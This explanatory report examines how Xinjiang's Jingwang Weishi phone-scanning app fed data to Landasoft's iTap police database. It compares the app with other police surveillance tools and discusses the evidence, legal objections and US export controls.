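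Landasoft did not answer a letter that Human Rights Watch sent in April 2023 about the database. In the week of the findings, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning mentioned Xinjiang while discussing Canadian sanctions, which she said were based on "lies and disinformation" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 5, 2023*, 2023). She used the same words about a US government report that alleged surveillance in Xinjiang, according to Anadolu Agency's *China dismisses US report on religious freedom claims* (2024). Neither statement addresses the master list or the phone searches.

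Human Rights Watch's main legal objection is that China's counterterrorism law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that prosecutors can use it against people who did not intend to kill or seriously hurt anyone. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Motherboard in 2019 that merely having "items that advocate terrorism" could lead to terrorism charges, although the law did not make clear what those items were. Jingwang Weishi made this worse because it listed banned files only by their hashes, so residents could not look up whether a recording was banned before the app reported them for having it.

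International human rights law requires governments to define crimes precisely. According to Human Rights Watch, governments may punish speech that directly encourages a crime, but laws against justifying or glorifying terrorism go too far. The organization considers punishing people for possessing material, with no intent to cause harm, a particularly severe threat to freedom of belief and expression. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects these freedoms, but has not ratified it.

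Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, raised a similar concern about China's security laws in general. She wrote to China's foreign minister after a UN review of the country's human rights record in November 2018. According to a briefing paper by ISHR (2023), a human rights organisation, she asked that China define its national security provisions "clearly and strictly". During the review, China had accepted recommendations from Austria and Belgium to bring those laws into line with international human rights law.

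## Where did the app's data go, and how did it fit into police surveillance?

Jingwang Weishi's reports went to a server belonging to the software company Landasoft and ended up in iTap, the data system the company built for the Urumqi police. The police also had other tools that took far more data from a phone. Data from at least one of these also went into the IJOP, the region-wide system that picks out people for officers to investigate. Nobody has shown that Jingwang Weishi's results went there too.

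### The trail to Landasoft

The app's digital signature carries the name "Landa". On its own that proves little, because Android developers make their own signing certificates and can enter any name they like. The certificate became valid on 28 April 2017, ten weeks before officials in Tianshan district ordered residents to install the app, so work on the app had probably begun by that April.

The upload address is stronger evidence. It contained the name "landaitap", and the Open Technology Fund's researchers found a login page for iTap on the same server. Much of the app's code is also in folders called "itap".

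In January 2021, The Intercept reported that about a dozen apps, including Jingwang Weishi, appeared to exchange data with the leaked police database. Human Rights Watch later found the table of search results in the database, which showed that the app's reports had reached iTap.

Landasoft's server also offered two related apps, both named "Public Security Bureau Safety Check". A settings file in one of them is a clue to how police may have used phone scans. Jingwang Weishi's version of the file gives Tianshan's district code as the source of the check and leaves a field called QBID empty. QB is probably short for *qingbao*, "intelligence". In the related app, the source is "BXAQ", the initials of Landasoft's tip-off app, Baixing Anquan, and the QBID is a mobile number followed by digits that look like a date and time, 11:45:12 on 8 June 2017.

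Someone filing a report in Baixing Anquan could apparently have attached a phone scan. The researchers do not discuss this feature, and one settings file is weak evidence for it. But this feature would explain why the version for residents had an unused field.

### From IBM reseller to police contractor

Landasoft, a Shanghai company, used to sell IBM's software. IBM bought i2, a program for analysing police data, in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police, according to the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). By April 2015, Landasoft was promoting similar software of its own at a closed-door exhibition in Xinjiang. A project manager wrote in a leaked email, "The platform is developed based on i2." Landasoft signed contracts with Xinjiang police that autumn.

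IBM told the Associated Press that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of any sale of i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. But leaked emails and marketing posts show Chinese agents selling i2 to police in Xinjiang. Both accounts could be true if resellers handled the sales. The Tribune's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police* lists over 20,000 internal Landasoft emails and a large company database among the investigation's sources. Landasoft did not respond to the Associated Press or The Intercept.

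The Intercept found that the police database often has a label for finding Uyghurs, and puts them in the same group as terrorists and former prisoners. Han Chinese have no such label. The database contradicts the Xinjiang government's statement to the Associated Press that its surveillance does not target any particular ethnic group.

### What iTap could do with the results

The leaked database takes up 52 gigabytes and has close to 250 million rows in over 1,600 tables. Jingwang Weishi's results are a small part of it. The Intercept also counted nearly 11 million text messages and seven million phone contacts from a 23-month period, and 11.8 million call records from a slightly shorter period. Jingwang Weishi didn't read any of these, so police must have collected them in other ways.

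The database also has about 255,000 records of phone hardware from those 23 months. Jingwang Weishi covered nearly five times as many phones in nine months, but collected much less data from each.

Police can learn more from a phone's identifiers when they can compare them with other records. For example, if a resident opened Jingwang Weishi in August 2017, and the app reported the phone's IMEI and number, an officer might find the same handset at a checkpoint in October with a new SIM card. A search for the IMEI would bring up the old number, which could lead to the earlier user because Chinese phone companies register numbers to identity cards. Police could make this connection even if neither phone check found a banned file.

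iTap was built for comparisons like this. According to Human Rights Watch, it combined people's contacts, locations, vehicles, bank accounts and internet accounts, and looked for hidden relationships among them. Landasoft's chief executive wanted the company to be China's version of Palantir, the US firm that sells data analysis to police and intelligence agencies. Human Rights Watch does not give an example of an officer using Jingwang Weishi's results in this way.

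### How the police tools differed

Jingwang Weishi was one of at least five tools that police and officials in Xinjiang used to search phones or report on people.

| Tool | Who held the phone | What it collected | Where the data went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jingwang Weishi | The resident, who kept the app | Phone identifiers; hashes, names and sizes of banned files | Landasoft's server, then iTap |
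| Fengcai | A border officer, who removed the app after use | Contacts, texts, call and calendar records, details of installed apps | A local police server; also iTap, according to Human Rights Watch |
| "Anti-terrorism sword" | An officer at a checkpoint | Contacts, messages and other phone contents | The IJOP |
| Baixing Anquan | The officer or citizen making a report | Tips about other people | The Urumqi police database |
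| IJOP app | An official | Personal details and answers to set questions about residents | The IJOP |

Police used plug-in devices they called "anti-terrorism swords" in street checks. The devices, which came from several manufacturers, copied data, compared pictures, recordings and documents with a list of prohibited items, and could display WeChat messages.

In one week of April 2018, officers searched 2,057 people in one neighbourhood, Qidaowan. They had searched nearly as many, 1,860, in a single week the month before. The April searches covered about 7% of the neighbourhood's population if each was of a different resident. The officers' report for the April week recorded no suspects.

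Some people switched to older phones to avoid the inconvenience of these checks, according to police documents that The Intercept read. Switching would also have kept Jingwang Weishi off their phones, since the app required Android.

Police also continued to search devices by hand. After one Chinese New Year holiday, a community in Urumqi inspected the phones and computers of workers returning to the city and reported finding no "violent and terrorist audio and video". Jingwang Weishi was supposed to find this material, so local officials evidently did not rely on the app alone.

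Baixing Anquan collected a different kind of information. The Xinjiang Documentation Project, an archive at the University of British Columbia, describes over 400,000 reports that state workers and civilians sent to the Urumqi police between April 2017 and April 2019. They used a Landasoft "Report App", which was almost certainly Baixing Anquan. Some wrote that Muslims were leaving their smartphones at home to avoid checks. Others complained that bread and meat were hard to find because police had taken away so many bakers and butchers.

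Many of the tips were useless. In one announcement, police told residents of Urumqi's high-tech zone to stop padding their numbers with reports of children urinating in a lift. But the tips were in the same database as Jingwang Weishi's results, so officers could in principle compare a neighbour's tip about someone with the scan results from that person's phone.

### Two apps called BXAQ

The initials BXAQ can refer to Baixing Anquan, a Landasoft reporting app, or to Fengcai, the border-police scanner that Cure53 examined in March 2019 under the name BXAQ.

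Baixing Anquan and Fengcai are easy to tell apart by their files. The Open Technology Fund's researchers received a copy of Baixing Anquan under the file name BXAQ_1.9.0. It was large, at about 55 megabytes, and its internal name included Landasoft's "itap". Fengcai's internal name includes "fiberhome", after FiberHome, a Chinese telecommunications company. Fengcai had a single screen with three functions: scan, upload and uninstall.

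The confusion may have started with the server. In a memo that Cure53 quotes, the Open Technology Fund wrote that the border app was on the same server as Jingwang Weishi and the IJOP app. Landasoft's server had "bxaq" in its address, but that probably referred to Baixing Anquan. Cure53 found that the border app sent its data to a local address.

Cure53 inferred from Fengcai's code that officers probably installed the app on an unlocked phone, connected the phone to a police Wi-Fi hotspot, ran the scan and uploaded the results. The hotspot may have been another phone, because the address in the code is one that Android phones commonly use when sharing their connection. Uninstalling the app removed everything except a small encrypted file with the date of the scan, perhaps left so that officers could check it next time.

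Besides contacts and messages, Fengcai recorded every installed app and searched the phone's storage for phone numbers and email addresses that Chinese apps had left there. Human Rights Watch reports that iTap received Fengcai's data but describes no table of Fengcai results, so the evidence linking Fengcai to iTap is weaker than the evidence for Jingwang Weishi.

### How certain were Cure53's findings?

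Cure53 examined two of these apps, and in both reports it graded its findings on a four-step scale:

- **Proven:** the code and the app's behaviour clearly indicate a human rights violation.
- **Evident:** the code strongly suggests one.
- **Assumed:** there are signs of one, but the wider context is unknown.
- **Unclear:** the testers did not confirm their initial suspicion.

The first report, Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"*, is dated 6 December 2018. Human Rights Watch requested it and the Open Technology Fund paid for it. In the introduction, Cure53 claims to have proven four violations, but the index lists only three findings as proven: fields for blood type and political views, the use of data on residents' electricity consumption, and a form for reporting suspicious tools. It lists a fourth, on tracking the use of VPNs and encrypted messaging apps, as "evident".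 Cure53 probably counted the two grades together.

"Proven" is a strong word for some of these findings. The form for suspicious tools lets an officer report materials for making explosives, which police in many countries would want to do. The testers could see the app's forms, but not what happened to anyone after an officer filled one in. They also assessed the apps against the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not bind China. In the Fengcai report, Cure53 wrote that it was not making a final legal judgment.

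That report has two "proven" findings, one on the information Fengcai gathered and one on its unprotected transfer. The comparison that led Cure53 to call Fengcai more intrusive than Jingwang Weishi is only "assumed". Cure53 suggested the difference might arise because police installed Fengcai without consent, but Urumqi residents had little choice about Jingwang Weishi either.

A single scan by Fengcai was clearly more intrusive than one by Jingwang Weishi, as Cure53 said, because only Fengcai copied private messages. The difference is smaller over a longer period, because Fengcai scanned a traveller's phone at the border, while Jingwang Weishi stayed on a resident's phone and searched it repeatedly.

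### Did the results reach the IJOP?

Officials used the IJOP app mainly to collect personal information, report suspicious activity, and carry out investigations that the system assigned. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), which drew on Cure53's work, found that the app recorded details as small as the colour of a person's car and treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The app also prompted officials to check phones for "violent audio-visual content".

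Much of the IJOP, the central system, seemed to run on simple rules. For example, if someone drove a car registered to another person, it would prompt officials to investigate. The Associated Press reported that the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017, and that most of them ended up in detention.

In a 2018 case from the Urumqi files, police received an IJOP order to investigate a WeChat group that was offering free travel to a relative of a supposed extremist. Officers picked up a Uyghur man who had never heard of the group. They wrote that they had no suspicion of him, but confiscated his phone and put his household under watch, apparently because of his eldest sister's religious activities. She and her husband had invited another couple to an online religious discussion group, and police recovered 168 religious audio files from the two couples. The second couple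 was sent to a re-education camp. The Intercept does not say how police found the audio files.

The Intercept reported that data from the anti-terrorism swords went into the IJOP. There is no comparable evidence for data from Jingwang Weishi. In 2023, Human Rights Watch traced the app's results to iTap, but wrote that the exact relationships among Xinjiang's surveillance systems were still unclear.

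The sources appear to disagree about who built the IJOP. In 2019, Human Rights Watch used procurement notices to identify the supplier as a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor. Another CETC company had developed the officials' app. But Kang reports that the IJOP ran on Landasoft's software. Landasoft's emails show engineers rushing to fix a software fault so that hundreds of people whom the system had wrongly classed as high-risk could be released.

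CETC may have held the main contract while Landasoft supplied the software for analysing the data. If so, moving Jingwang Weishi's results from iTap to the IJOP would have been fairly easy, since one company worked on both systems. But that would not show that the transfer happened.

The app's results would have been useful to the IJOP, which received data from "Wi-Fi sniffers", devices that record the hardware addresses of nearby phones but not who owns them. Jingwang Weishi collected the same kind of address together with a phone number. Anyone with both sets of data could have worked out who owned many of the phones the sniffers had detected, including phones with no banned files.

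### Compulsory apps and phone checks in later years

Police phone checks have spread beyond Xinjiang, but not always with an app. Human Rights Watch reported that police elsewhere in China searched phones after the "white paper" protests against Covid restrictions in late 2022, and that officers in Tibetan areas made similar checks. In both cases, they seemed to be checking the phones by hand.

The closest known parallel to Jingwang Weishi is the National Anti-Fraud Centre app, which China's Ministry of Public Security released in March 2021. Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024) includes the account of a Tibetan refugee from Golog, in Qinghai province, who had to install the app at a police checkpoint on the way home from school. Officers at the next checkpoint made people reinstall the app if they had deleted it.

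This app could identify its user more directly than Jingwang Weishi. To register, people had to scan their faces while holding up their identity cards. The app could also check which other apps were on the phone. Chinese users have complained that police questioned them after they visited foreign financial news sites.

However, the app has a real purpose, warning people about online fraud and letting them report it. Turquoise Roof tested what the app could access, but it partly inferred, from that access and from other police systems in the region, that the data feeds wider surveillance of Tibetans. The checkpoint account is a single testimony. It is good evidence that police forced people to install an app, but not of how widely they did so in Tibet.

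### US export controls

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them without a licence. They included the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, the Urumqi bureau and eight companies. Among the companies were Meiya Pico, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, and Hikvision, a camera maker that had won a contract to supply equipment for the IJOP. The department added FiberHome in 2020.

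Landasoft was not among the eight companies. Neither Human Rights Watch in 2023 nor Kang in 2025 mentions a later listing, though both discuss the company's work for Xinjiang police. Kang reports that Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in 2018. Amazon said Landasoft used its services very little, and not for the software behind the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft said it had deleted any Landasoft data.

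Export controls could not have done much to stop Jingwang Weishi itself, a 1.3-megabyte app that compared hashes. Any competent programmer could have written it without restricted technology. The databases behind it were more vulnerable to export controls, because police systems in Xinjiang relied on American server and database software.

That dependence has lessened but not disappeared. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026) studied government and company records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for C4ADS, a Washington research organisation. The study drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026). Public security bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment, and Hikvision was still a major manufacturer of what they bought, despite US sanctions. Kondi argues for measures aimed at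 distributors and the agencies that use the equipment, because China's own industry can increasingly supply the police without foreign manufacturers.
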